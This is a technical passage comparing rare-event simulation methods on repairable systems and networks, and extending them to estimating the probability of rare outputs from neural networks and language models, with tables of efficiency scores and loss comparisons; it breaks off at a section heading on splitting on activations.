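### Two minutes on repairable systems

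Reijsbergen and colleagues gave each of four methods about two minutes of simulation on two models published by Carrasco. One is a fault-tolerant database with ten component types, two kinds of failure, and processors that can bring down other processors. The other is a control system with 39 component types. The methods estimated the unavailability, which is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the database and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the control system.

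| System and method | Runs | Preparation | 95% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, crude Monte Carlo | 32.2 million | none | ±8.1% | 1 |
| Database, balanced biasing | 27,396 | none | ±14.9% | 0.30 |
| Database, Path-ZVA (distance) | 2.6 million | 6 s | ±0.23% | 1,179 |
| Database, Path-ZVA (dominant paths) | 2.7 million | 5 s | ±0.19% | 1,848 |
| Control system, crude Monte Carlo | 20.8 million | none | ±50.7% | 1 |
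| Control system, balanced biasing | 3,008 | none | ±77.8% | 0.43 |
| Control system, Path-ZVA (distance) | 0.8 million | 449 s | ±0.94% | 610 |
| Control system, Path-ZVA (dominant paths) | 0.9 million | 478 s | ±0.38% | 3,627 |

Balanced biasing did worse than crude Monte Carlo on both systems. On the database, its variance per run was 347 times lower, but each run took 4.4 milliseconds instead of 3.7 microseconds, or 1,172 times as long, so it was only 0.30 times as efficient. Reijsbergen and colleagues explain that a failure probability of one half makes the runs much longer. Crude Monte Carlo runs usually return to full health very quickly, while Path-ZVA runs soon reach either system failure or a state in which importance sampling switches off.

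An older test of balanced biasing gave the opposite result. On the 36-component computer, which closely resembles this database, balanced biasing lowered the total effort by the factor of 415 mentioned earlier. Nicola and colleagues report that the variance fell only by a factor of 167, so a run of balanced biasing must have taken less time there than a run of crude Monte Carlo. The variance gains in the two tests are similar (167 and 347), so the gap between the scores of 415 and 0.30 comes almost entirely from the time per run. The software may explain part of this gap, because Reijsbergen and colleagues used a general Java framework that they had not optimised for speed.

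They also list Carrasco's own results for a refined version of failure-distance biasing, which scored 8,113 on the control system, against 3,627 for Path-ZVA. They attribute its lead to paths that leave the region Path-ZVA explores, because those paths contribute a relatively large share of the answer on this system. Carrasco's method computes the distance to failure for every state.

However, Carrasco's timings come from different hardware and software, and Reijsbergen and colleagues call the comparison "at best indicative". Carrasco's printed scores also don't match the other figures in the same table. On the control system, Carrasco's interval of ±0.15% after 319 seconds implies a score of about 43,000, five times the printed one. For the database, the printed score is 268 and the implied one is about 1,300. In a second version of the database, with less evenly matched failure rates, Path-ZVA's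 better score is 1,011, while Carrasco's is 285 as printed or about 1,500 as implied, so the ranking depends on which of Carrasco's scores is right.

### The cost of preparation

On the control system, Path-ZVA's preparation took four times as long as its simulation. The scores above include that time. Without it, the dominant-path version would score about 18,000 instead of 3,627.

A program does this preparation only once, so the score depends on how much precision the user wants. For an interval of ±3.8%, Path-ZVA would need 478 seconds of preparation and only 1.2 seconds of simulation. Crude Monte Carlo would need almost six hours, so the score would be about 45. In a simulation that ran for days, the preparation time would hardly matter and the score would approach 18,000.

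The user's choice of ε also affects computing time. For the database, Reijsbergen and colleagues set ε to 0.001 instead of Carrasco's 0.00072. This greatly reduced the number of states the program had to explore and the preparation time, without noticeably harming precision.

Other timings leave out such computing time. *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* combined several estimators with the algorithm by Dagum and colleagues, which begins with trial runs to get rough values for the mean and variance, but the paper reported only the time of the final stage. It also notes that there is no formal guidance on how many pilot runs to do for generalised splitting.

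### Simplifying the network during sampling

For networks, cut-based importance sampling needs a maximum-flow calculation for each link it draws. Tuffin found that this made it take 16 times as long as crude Monte Carlo on the dodecahedron. At ε = 0.1 its variance is 260 times lower, which gives a score of about 16 after accounting for the extra time. The score rises to about 1.1 million at ε = 0.01 and about 10 billion at ε = 0.001.

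Merging parallel links and links in a row as the program goes along can improve both the variance and the time. The gain in the last column is the reduction in variance multiplied by the reduction in time:

| ε | Reductions | Variance per run | Running time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | after each draw | 5.55 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | before each draw | 3.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.3 | 4.2 |
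| 0.01 | none | 1.17 × 10⁻¹³ | 14.4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | after each draw | 9.89 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | before each draw | 4.50 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | none | 1.27 × 10⁻²⁰ | 14.9 | 1 |
| 0.001 | after each draw | 9.55 × 10⁻²¹ | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | before each draw | 2.41 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 | 10.4 |

Reducing the network before each draw about halves the running time of the plain method at ε = 0.01 and 0.001. The program has to copy the network twice and simplify both copies, but the simplified networks have fewer links left to draw, and their most likely cut is quicker to find.

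A method this slow is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance a lot, and it may not do so when links fail often. On the dodecahedron with links that fail 30% of the time, recursive variance reduction lowers the variance by a factor of 15, and combining it with cut-based sampling lowers it by a factor of 8. Tuffin gives no times for these methods, but if they also took 16 times as long per run, crude Monte Carlo would be more efficient than both. When links are very reliable, the combination is probably the best choice. At ε = 0.0001 its variance is about 12 times lower than that of cut-based sampling alone, so it is more efficient unless each run takes about 12 times as long.

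### The turnip and splitting

The turnip's advantage over splitting on the dodecahedron grows as failure becomes rarer. At λ = 0.001, the products in Botev and colleagues' test are 0.013 for the turnip and 0.023 for splitting, so the turnip is less than twice as efficient as splitting. Splitting's running time is roughly proportional to its number of levels, which increases as u falls, while the turnip takes about 45 seconds per million runs at either value of λ.

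How a method is programmed matters almost as much as which method is chosen. Botev and colleagues ran plain permutation Monte Carlo three times on the same network with the same million orders of shocks, so the variance was identical each time. The run took 62 seconds with a general matrix method for the final probability, 35 seconds with a formula that works when all shocks have the same rate, and 17 seconds with that formula and a search that started from the end of each order.

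The best version of the turnip also depends on the network. Botev and colleagues tested two separate chains of 101 links between A and B, where about three shocks are enough to disconnect A from B. The version with anti-shocks, which did best on the dodecahedron, works backwards from a fully failed network and has to remove about 200 shocks. Both versions had the same relative error, but the one with anti-shocks was 20 times slower.

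With three dodecahedra in parallel, splitting takes the lead even when failure is fairly common. At λ = 0.1, where u is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, a million runs gave these results:

| Method | Squared relative error per run | Time | Work-normalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Monte Carlo, anti-shocks | 2,410 | 52 s | 0.13 |
| Turnip, anti-shocks | 1,473 | 215 s | 0.32 |
| Generalised splitting | 31 | 1,094 s | 0.034 |

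The turnip has a lower variance than permutation Monte Carlo here but takes four times as long, so the simpler method is more efficient.

### Grids, power networks and hashing

*Principled Network Reliability Approximation* compares more methods, all written in Python and run on a single core of the same processor. The test networks were square grids with up to 100 nodes on a side and link failure probabilities from ½ down to about 0.00003. Recursive variance reduction did best in the two-terminal tests on grids, with scores above 10 million in some cases. It benefits because a grid has only a few smallest cuts and the method finds all of them. At a link failure probability of about 0.008, some methods did no better than crude Monte Carlo.

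All the scores tended to fall as the grid grew. Crude Monte Carlo only draws the links and checks the connection, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes in a sparse network. The other methods take time proportional to at least the square of that number. If the link failure probability stays the same, crude Monte Carlo should therefore overtake each of them on a large enough grid.

The hashing method was practical only when links failed often. At a link failure probability of 1/32, the extra links it needs turn a 10 × 10 grid with 180 links into a counting problem with 900 link variables. The tests used link failure probabilities of ½, ⅛ and 1/32. They set the error tolerance at 80% because the runs would have timed out with a tighter one, but the actual errors were much smaller.

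The paper also tested the hashing method on the power transmission networks of 58 US cities, for every pair of nodes, with links that fail 12.5% of the time. In some cases, hashing ran out of time even at the 80% tolerance. On the same networks, crude Monte Carlo with a stopping rule guaranteed a 20% tolerance, though its running time was proportional to 1/u. Hashing avoids that factor in theory, because the number of calls to its satisfiability solver does not grow in proportion to 1/u, but the number of extra links limits it in practice to problems that crude Monte Carlo can also handle.

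### Where exact solvers win

Some of these problems could be solved without an estimator. On the distributed database with a repairer for each component type, Path-ZVA took 25 minutes for 10,000 runs at ε = 0.01, with a confidence interval of ±1.4%. Its preparation alone took 1.4 seconds, longer than PRISM usually needed to solve the whole problem.

Under first come, first served repair, where PRISM had no answer to offer, Path-ZVA needed only 47 seconds, 42 of them for preparation.

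For networks, a solver based on decision diagrams computed exact values for every grid up to 10 × 10. The 10 × 10 grid has about 10⁵⁴ combinations of working and failed links, all of which a brute-force program would have to check. On larger grids, the solver was limited by its memory use. It also solved many of the power networks, which have a small treewidth. *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* used the solver's answers to calculate the variance of crude Monte Carlo exactly, which made the scores more reliable.

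### Errors that a confidence interval hides

A score depends on a measured variance, which can be badly wrong. For several of Botev and colleagues' larger networks, a short calculation gives an approximate value of u. In a square lattice with A and B at opposite corners, each corner has two connections. A shock to either the link or the neighbouring node breaks a connection, so four pairs of shocks isolate each corner and u is about 8λ². Three dodecahedra in parallel fail with probability about (16λ³)³. In a complete graph with 30 nodes and λ = 0.1, A loses its connection through each of the 28 other nodes with probability 0.1813 and its direct link to B with probability 0.0952. The same holds for B, so u is about 2 × 0.1813²⁸ × 0.0952.

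| Network | Calculated u | Splitting | Turnip, anti-shocks | Turnip's estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 lattice, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 30% |
| 40 × 40 lattice, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 100% |
| Three dodecahedra, λ = 0.001 | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 75% |
| Complete graph, λ = 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻²² | 3.3 × 10⁻²² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸³ | 98% |

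The turnip's estimate for the complete graph is 61 orders of magnitude too low. The reported error of 98% is a warning, but it doesn't show how wrong the estimate is. If a single run supplies almost the whole average, the estimated standard error is about 100% of the estimate, however far the estimate is from the truth, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about three times the estimate. Botev and colleagues call the work-normalised variances from such runs meaningless.

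Splitting can also be wrong, though by much less. On the 40 × 40 lattice at λ = 10⁻¹⁰, 10,000 runs gave 5.0 × 10⁻²⁰ with a standard error of 12%, while the calculated value is 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Botev and colleagues noticed that the version with anti-shocks gave 8.9 × 10⁻²⁰, so they repeated both with 100,000 runs and got about 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰ from each.

Vaisman and colleagues made a similar check on a network with an exact formula. A direct link and 50 two-link routes join A and B. Each link fails with probability 0.1, so u is 0.1 × 0.19⁵⁰, or 8.66 × 10⁻³⁸. With 100,000 runs, the turnip gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁴¹. Its estimated error was 76.5%, but its true error was 99.7%. The split-turnip, which copies the turnip's unfinished sequences of repairs, had an estimated error of 2.48% and a true error of 2.41%. Vaisman and colleagues matched the two methods by number of sequences and gave no times, so this test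 compares accuracy, not efficiency.

A narrow confidence interval can still miss the exact value. Besides the miss at ε = 0.1 described earlier, Path-ZVA missed the exact value for the distributed database at ε = 0.03, again with a repairer for each component type. The simulation took almost 14 minutes and gave 1.802 × 10⁻⁴ with an interval of ±1.7%. The exact value, computed with PRISM, was 1.859 × 10⁻⁴, more than three standard errors higher.

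## How does a rare neural network output resemble a system failure?

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each of which adds up its inputs with positive or negative weights and passes on a result. A language model is a large neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. After training, the weights are fixed, so any randomness comes from the input or from the random draws that pick the output tokens. A model with random input resembles a network whose links fail at random, and a model with random token draws resembles a repairable system that may reach a failed state. This comparison is an inference from the definitions in the two fields, as the papers on neural networks do not set it out. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) come close in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for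 Large Language Models*, where they note that engineers already use importance sampling in reliability work but that adapting it to language models remains an open challenge.

### Random inputs to a fixed model

Wu and Hilton's problem is the closest match to a network without repair. They draw each token of an input independently, run a fixed model, and ask how often a chosen token gets the highest score. The same input always gives the same result. Let P(x) be the product of the probabilities of the tokens in input x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the chosen token comes out on top and 0 if not. The probability they want is

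Σ φ(x) · P(x),

summed over all inputs, which is the formula for two-terminal unreliability with tokens in place of links. The sum is finite, but their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If every token can appear in every position, an input of seven tokens has about 6 × 10³² possible values, more than a network of 100 links has combinations.

A minimal cut corresponds to a smallest set of token choices that produces the output whatever the other tokens are, such as one particular word in third place and another in fifth. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, use sets of this kind, called prime implicants, to explain the decisions of small networks. The full correspondence is as follows:

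| Reliability theory | Random input, fixed model | Text generated token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Links or components | Input tokens, drawn independently | Output tokens, each depending on the earlier ones |
| State of the system | The whole input | The text so far |
| Structure function or failed state | Whether the output has the property | Whether the text so far counts as a failure |
| Minimal cut or dominant path | Smallest set of tokens that forces the output | Most likely text that ends in failure |
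| Exact answer | Sum over all inputs | First-step equations over all texts |

### Text generated one token at a time

A model writes text by drawing each token with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, treat this process as a Markov chain whose states are the possible texts so far. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a Markov chain, in which a refusal to answer is a state that the model never leaves. Nazeri and colleagues likewise make failure permanent by defining every continuation of a harmful text as harmful. A text that ends without failure corresponds to a system's return to full health.

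The first-step equations hold unchanged, with γ(x) as the probability that text x ends in failure. They are easier to solve here than for a repairable system because every step makes the text longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. Spieker and colleagues therefore need only one backward pass through the states, and the loops of likely transitions that ruined balanced failure biasing can't occur.

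The number of states is a much bigger problem. In a repairable system, different sequences of events often lead to the same state, but different texts are always different states. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens gives 2.3 billion two-token texts, more than the 2.1 billion states of the database with first come, first served repair. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes building the full chain as possible in theory but highly inefficient, and keeps only the most likely tokens up to a maximum length.

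Spieker and colleagues also trim the chain, but they keep track of the probability they drop. Their main example is a small model with 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible inputs, which plans the manufacturing steps for a part. The program drops any token with a probability below 0.5% and any text with a probability below 1 in 10,000, and it collects the dropped probability in a single state. The dropped probability also includes that of texts cut off at the length limit. The true probability of a result lies between the value for the trimmed chain and that value plus the dropped probability. The chains averaged 934 states for a version of the model trained on 1% of the data and 16 for one trained on 10%.

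This interval is useful for common failures. A failure with a probability of one in a million would be lost in the dropped part, because each text that leads to it falls below the cutoff. The program can restore the branches with the most dropped probability, but it would have to restore a great many. Spieker and colleagues warn that a result of zero for a rule violation does not prove that none exists.

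One method finds the most likely text that breaks a rule by running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with the same step lengths, −log p, that L'Ecuyer and Tuffin used for repairable systems. Nazeri and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the failing branches that their search finds. Because the branches never overlap, the sum is a lower bound on the total probability of failure, however the search chose them.

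Zero-variance sampling also applies to language models, with tokens in place of failures and repairs. Mathematicians call the change it makes to the probabilities a Doob transform. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent method that approximates such a transform to make a language model produce high-probability texts more often.

### A neuron with six inputs

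A single neuron is small enough to compare with the five-link bridge. Suppose it has six inputs, each of which is on with probability ε = 0.01 and off otherwise. Two heavy inputs have weight 2 and four light ones have weight 1. The neuron fires if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least 4. There are 64 combinations:

| Inputs on | Combinations | Combinations that fire the neuron | Their total probability |
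|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 9.606 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.552 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 1.470 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.94 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

The neuron fires with probability 1.117 in 10,000. As a polynomial, this is

ε² + 12ε³ − 27ε⁴ + 20ε⁵ − 5ε⁶.

The neuron has 14 minimal triggering sets, which correspond to minimal cuts. One contains the two heavy inputs, 12 contain a heavy input and two light ones, and one contains all four light inputs. The first two terms of the polynomial come from the sets with two and three inputs, as in the cut-set expansion for networks. At ε = 0.01, the pair of heavy inputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is 90% of the total. Its share is 51% at ε = 0.1 and 99% at ε = 0.001, so a single cause dominates as ε shrinks.

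Cut-based importance sampling also works if the most likely triggering set replaces the most likely cut. Finding that set is easy for one neuron whose inputs are equally likely, because the program can take the inputs with the largest weights first. If the sampler draws inputs with large weights before those with small weights, the relative error per run is 0.67, compared with 95 for crude Monte Carlo.

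### One negative weight

If the last weight is −1 instead of 1, turning on both heavy inputs still gives a total of 4, which fires the neuron. Turning on the sixth input as well lowers the total to 3, and the neuron does not fire, even though the set of active inputs still contains the heavy pair. This cannot happen with minimal cuts, since breaking more links never reconnects A and B. We can therefore no longer tell from a list of minimal sets which combinations fire the neuron.

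The probability changes only slightly, to 1.049 in 10,000, because the sixth input is rarely on. If the sixth input is on 99% of the time, however, the neuron fires only about 4 times in a million. Both heavy inputs are still on together once in 10,000 times, so an estimate based on that pair would be about 25 times too high.

For a single neuron, relabelling solves the problem. If we replace the sixth input with its opposite, which is on when the original is off, its weight becomes +1 and the neuron needs a total of 5 to fire. The minimal sets are then both heavy inputs with any one of the other four, or one heavy input with any three of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons in this way, with each neuron firing if at least k items on a list are true. Each item says either that a particular input is on or that it is off.

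Relabelling can fail to make a system monotone when there are two layers. Suppose one neuron fires if at least one of two inputs is on, a second fires if both are on, and the output neuron fires if the first does and the second does not. The output then fires when exactly one input is on. Turning on an input turns the output on if the other input is off, but turns it off if the other input is on, so no choice of labels makes the system monotone. Wu and Hilton's example of a token whose score is high only when the last two input tokens are identical has the same structure.

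### Counting failing inputs exactly

When a neural network has only on-or-off inputs, finding its probability of failure is a counting problem, as it is for a system of links that each fail half the time. Most of this work concerns binarised neural networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron is on or off. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, point out that if all combinations of the n inputs are equally likely, the probability of failure is the number of combinations that cause a failure divided by 2ⁿ. They prove that counting these combinations is #P-hard. For ordinary deep networks, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that counting the failing inputs is #P-complete and deciding whether any exist is NP-complete.

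*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts failing inputs by splitting the inputs into smaller regions until every input in a region fails or none does. The method resembles factoring a network on one link at a time. In the paper's worked example, 8,951 of 10,201 points break the safety rule.

Zhang and colleagues use decision diagrams instead. They trained binarised networks to recognise handwritten digits from shrunken images and tried to build a diagram covering every possible input:

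| On-or-off inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Time | Branching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | more than 8 hours | not finished |

The network with 36 inputs has 69 billion possible input combinations, so checking a million per second would take 19 hours. Decision diagrams solved a grid with 180 links but could not handle the neural network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons, probably because the border between what the program has processed and what remains is larger in the neural network. Each link in a grid touches only two nodes, whereas every input in these neural networks feeds every neuron in the first layer, so the program has to keep a running total for all those neurons at once. A single neuron needs only one running total, and Zhang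 and colleagues prove that its diagram stays small.

We can handle much larger networks if we look only at inputs close to a given image. For a network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues covered all of the about 320 trillion images that differ from the original in at most six pixels. Building the diagram took four minutes on average.

Baluta and colleagues' tool uses random hashing, which *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* uses to estimate the reliability of networks of links. The tool's running time does not depend on how rare the failures are. In tests on 84 binarised neural networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, it answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours.

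Exact counts from decision diagrams provided a check on the hashing tool, which is meant to give an answer within a factor of 1.8 of the truth at least 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that 89 of its 115 answers were that close, three fewer than the 92 needed to reach 80%, a gap that could easily be chance. Their own method was 5 to 1,340 times faster on these problems.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a faster hashing counter that handles each neuron's rule directly. Earlier tools translated the rule into many small logical clauses with extra variables. They compared counters on a benchmark of 960 questions from Baluta and colleagues, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

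| Counter | Type of answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC, with neurons translated into clauses | approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB, with neurons translated into linear inequalities | approximate | 816 |
| New counter, with neurons handled directly | approximate | 868 |

The new counter can also write a certificate that a separate, formally verified program checks. This pipeline gave certified answers to 827 questions, while the best earlier one gave 41. The certificates cover each step of the calculation but not the random choices, so an answer can still be wrong by chance. While developing the pipeline, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed.

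*QVIP* (2022) judges that decision-diagram methods can hardly be extended to networks with weights of several bits. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, exact results exist only for very small cases. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) checked small transformers that can be read as programs, in some cases on every input up to a fixed size. The checks revealed failures that tests on sampled inputs had missed. On a task that involves counting repeated items, models trained with added examples of larger counts answered every input in the checked range correctly.

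### Monotonicity

Reliability systems are usually monotone, meaning that a further component failure never makes the system work again. Trained networks lack this property, as counts by Zhang and colleagues show. One network with 100 inputs misclassified 44.8% of altered images when at most two pixels differed from the original, 38.6% for at most three and 44.7% for at most four, averaged over ten images. In a monotone system, this share could never fall as the number of changes grew. In the bridge, for example, the share of combinations that separate A from B never falls as more links fail.

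Some of the earlier guarantees depend on this property. The proof that cut-based sampling keeps its importance weights within a fixed range uses the fact that any cut of the network after a link is set to working was already a cut before. The property also lets a program stop drawing links as soon as every link in one cut has failed. For a neural network with negative weights, the program can stop only when the inputs drawn so far determine the output regardless of the rest.

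### Dominant causes

In the proofs for reliable systems, ε goes to zero, and a few minimal cuts or paths then account for almost all failures. A trained model that receives random inputs has a fixed input distribution with no such parameter, and a rare output may have an enormous number of extremely unlikely causes.

If a neuron has 100 inputs, each on with probability ½, and fires when at least 75 are on, it fires about 2.8 times in 10 million. There are 2.4 × 10²³ minimal sets of inputs that trigger it, each with probability 2.6 × 10⁻²³, so listing likely causes would not help. The probability is still easy to estimate by raising every input's probability to 0.75, which gives a relative error of 2.2 per run, compared with about 1,900 for crude Monte Carlo. But this method works because all the inputs have the same effect, which is not the case in a trained network.

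Generated text has a natural counterpart to ε, although none of these papers uses it for this purpose. A model gives each token a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If ε = e^(−1/T) and one token has nearly all the probability, a token whose score is lower by g has a probability of about ε^g, the same form as the failure rates in a highly reliable Markovian system. As the temperature falls to zero, the failing text with the smallest total gap in scores accounts for nearly all of the failure probability, as long as no other failing text has the same gap.

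At ordinary temperatures, a rare output may not resemble a system failure. Suppose one failing text requires a single token with a gap of 10, while 1,000 other failing texts each require two tokens with gaps of 6. At T = 1, the 1,000 texts together are 135 times as likely as the first one. At T = 0.2, they are about a twentieth as likely. A method that counts only the most likely failing text would be accurate at T = 0.2 but would miss more than 99% of the failure probability at T = 1.

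### Finding a trigger

The good estimators for reliable systems also depend on fast algorithms for finding the most likely cut or path to failure. For a deep neural network, even deciding whether any input triggers the rare output is NP-complete. For generated text, a shortest-path search works only after a program has built the relevant part of the chain. Zhang and colleagues can extract prime implicants from a decision diagram, but building the diagram is the computationally demanding step.

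The difficulty of finding a trigger also makes approximate counting harder than it is for networks of links. An estimate within 10% of the true count must be zero when the count is zero and positive otherwise, so a fast method that guaranteed this accuracy would also decide whether any failing input exists. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no such method exists for binarised networks unless NP equals RP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem in NP. This argument doesn't apply to two-terminal unreliability, because breaking every link always separates A from B. That is one reason the difficulty of approximating it is still an open question.

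Some neural networks have no failing inputs in the region of interest. This was true for 125 of the 960 questions in the benchmark, and Yang and colleagues produced checked proofs for 124 of them. Simulation cannot prove this, because a search that finds no failing input may have missed one. Parulekar and Liu report that searches often miss the inputs that trigger the rarest outputs of language models.

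## What happened when such estimators were tried on language models?

Wu and Hilton began these experiments in a paper first posted in 2024. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal digits, English words, Spanish words and Python code. Each input had 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens. For each model and kind of input, they chose up to 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

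Each estimator could run the model about 65,536 times per target. With that many runs, crude Monte Carlo returns zero 94% of the time for a target with a probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried four alternatives, two that search for inputs and two that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers.

### Searching for triggers

The first importance sampling method keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It uses gradients to estimate s, the average amount by which each possible token at each position raises the target's score. It then multiplies that token's probability by e^(s/T), where T controls the strength of the change. Since s depends on the inputs drawn, the program draws 256 inputs and then updates s, and does this 256 times. In the network problem, this is like raising each link's failure probability by a different amount.

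The method assumes that the tokens' effects are additive. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, the method can favour one token in both positions, but it then rarely draws other matching pairs.

The second method samples whole inputs x with probability proportional to P(x) · e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score. Zero-variance sampling would use P(x) · φ(x), and the method replaces the yes-or-no rule φ(x) with a smooth function of the score. A program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probabilities under the distribution. It discards the first third of the walk.

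Wu and Hilton chose T for both methods using targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Similarly, one can check a network estimator at ε = 0.1 before reducing ε.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for a triggering one. They record its activations, which here are the 512 numbers the last step uses to compute the token scores.

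One estimator, the recombination method, splits each list of 512 numbers into two uncorrelated parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and reports the share in which the target wins. Suppose the target wins only when each part has an unusual value, and each unusual value occurs once in 30,000 runs. The original lists contain about two of each value, probably never together, but about five of the artificial lists contain both. Five in 4.3 billion is close to the true probability of 1.1 in a billion if the two parts are independent. But if the two unusual values never occur together in the real model, the true probability is zero and the method still gives the same estimate.

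The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the reference probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input, where lower is better:

| Model | Best constant guess | Bell curve | Recombination | Independent tokens | Random walk |
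|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. Of the two, the random walk did better on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Its loss was 1.48, the same as if every estimate were 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high.

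However, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search finds an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. A zero becomes b, a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu object that this correction uses the reference probabilities, which nobody has when estimating an unknown risk.

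They propose a loss that needs no correction. If γ is the true probability and g the estimate, the loss is

γ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − γ) / (t + s)^α dt,

where the integral runs from γ to g. The small shift s keeps the integrand finite at t = 0, and so keeps the loss finite when g is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same at any rarity. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With α = 2 and no shift, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost the same. A further option gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

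With the shifts that Parulekar and Liu chose, the formula gives these values:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30 million |

An estimate of zero increases the loss far more for a relatively common target than for a very rare one. If a method often returns zero, its average loss therefore depends heavily on the more common targets it missed and on the choice of s.

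Parulekar and Liu rescored three of the earlier methods without the correction, after fixing a bug in the published code for recombination. They also added a splitting method of their own. The averages, rounded, were:

| Model | α | Independent tokens | Random walk | Recombination | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
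| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance sampling methods fall from first place to last because they often return exactly zero for the rarest targets. In reliability terms, a zero means that the program never sampled a dominant path. Balanced failure biasing had the same problem on Tuffin's system with 12 components of each type. A zero is easy to recognise as a failure, but a search that finds a few minor triggers and misses the main one returns a small positive number that looks like a valid estimate.

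The ranking of the two activation methods also depends on α. Splitting does better at α = 1.5, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and recombination does better at α = 2. Recombination tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets, and at α = 2 the loss is 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate but about 990 for a thousandfold underestimate. Someone auditing for a catastrophic failure might prefer this bias, but someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms would not.

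Neither method is accurate by the standards of the network tests. The best average at α = 1.5 is 17. An estimator that was wrong by a factor of about 110 on every target would get that average, but a few much larger errors could also produce it.

### Splitting on activations

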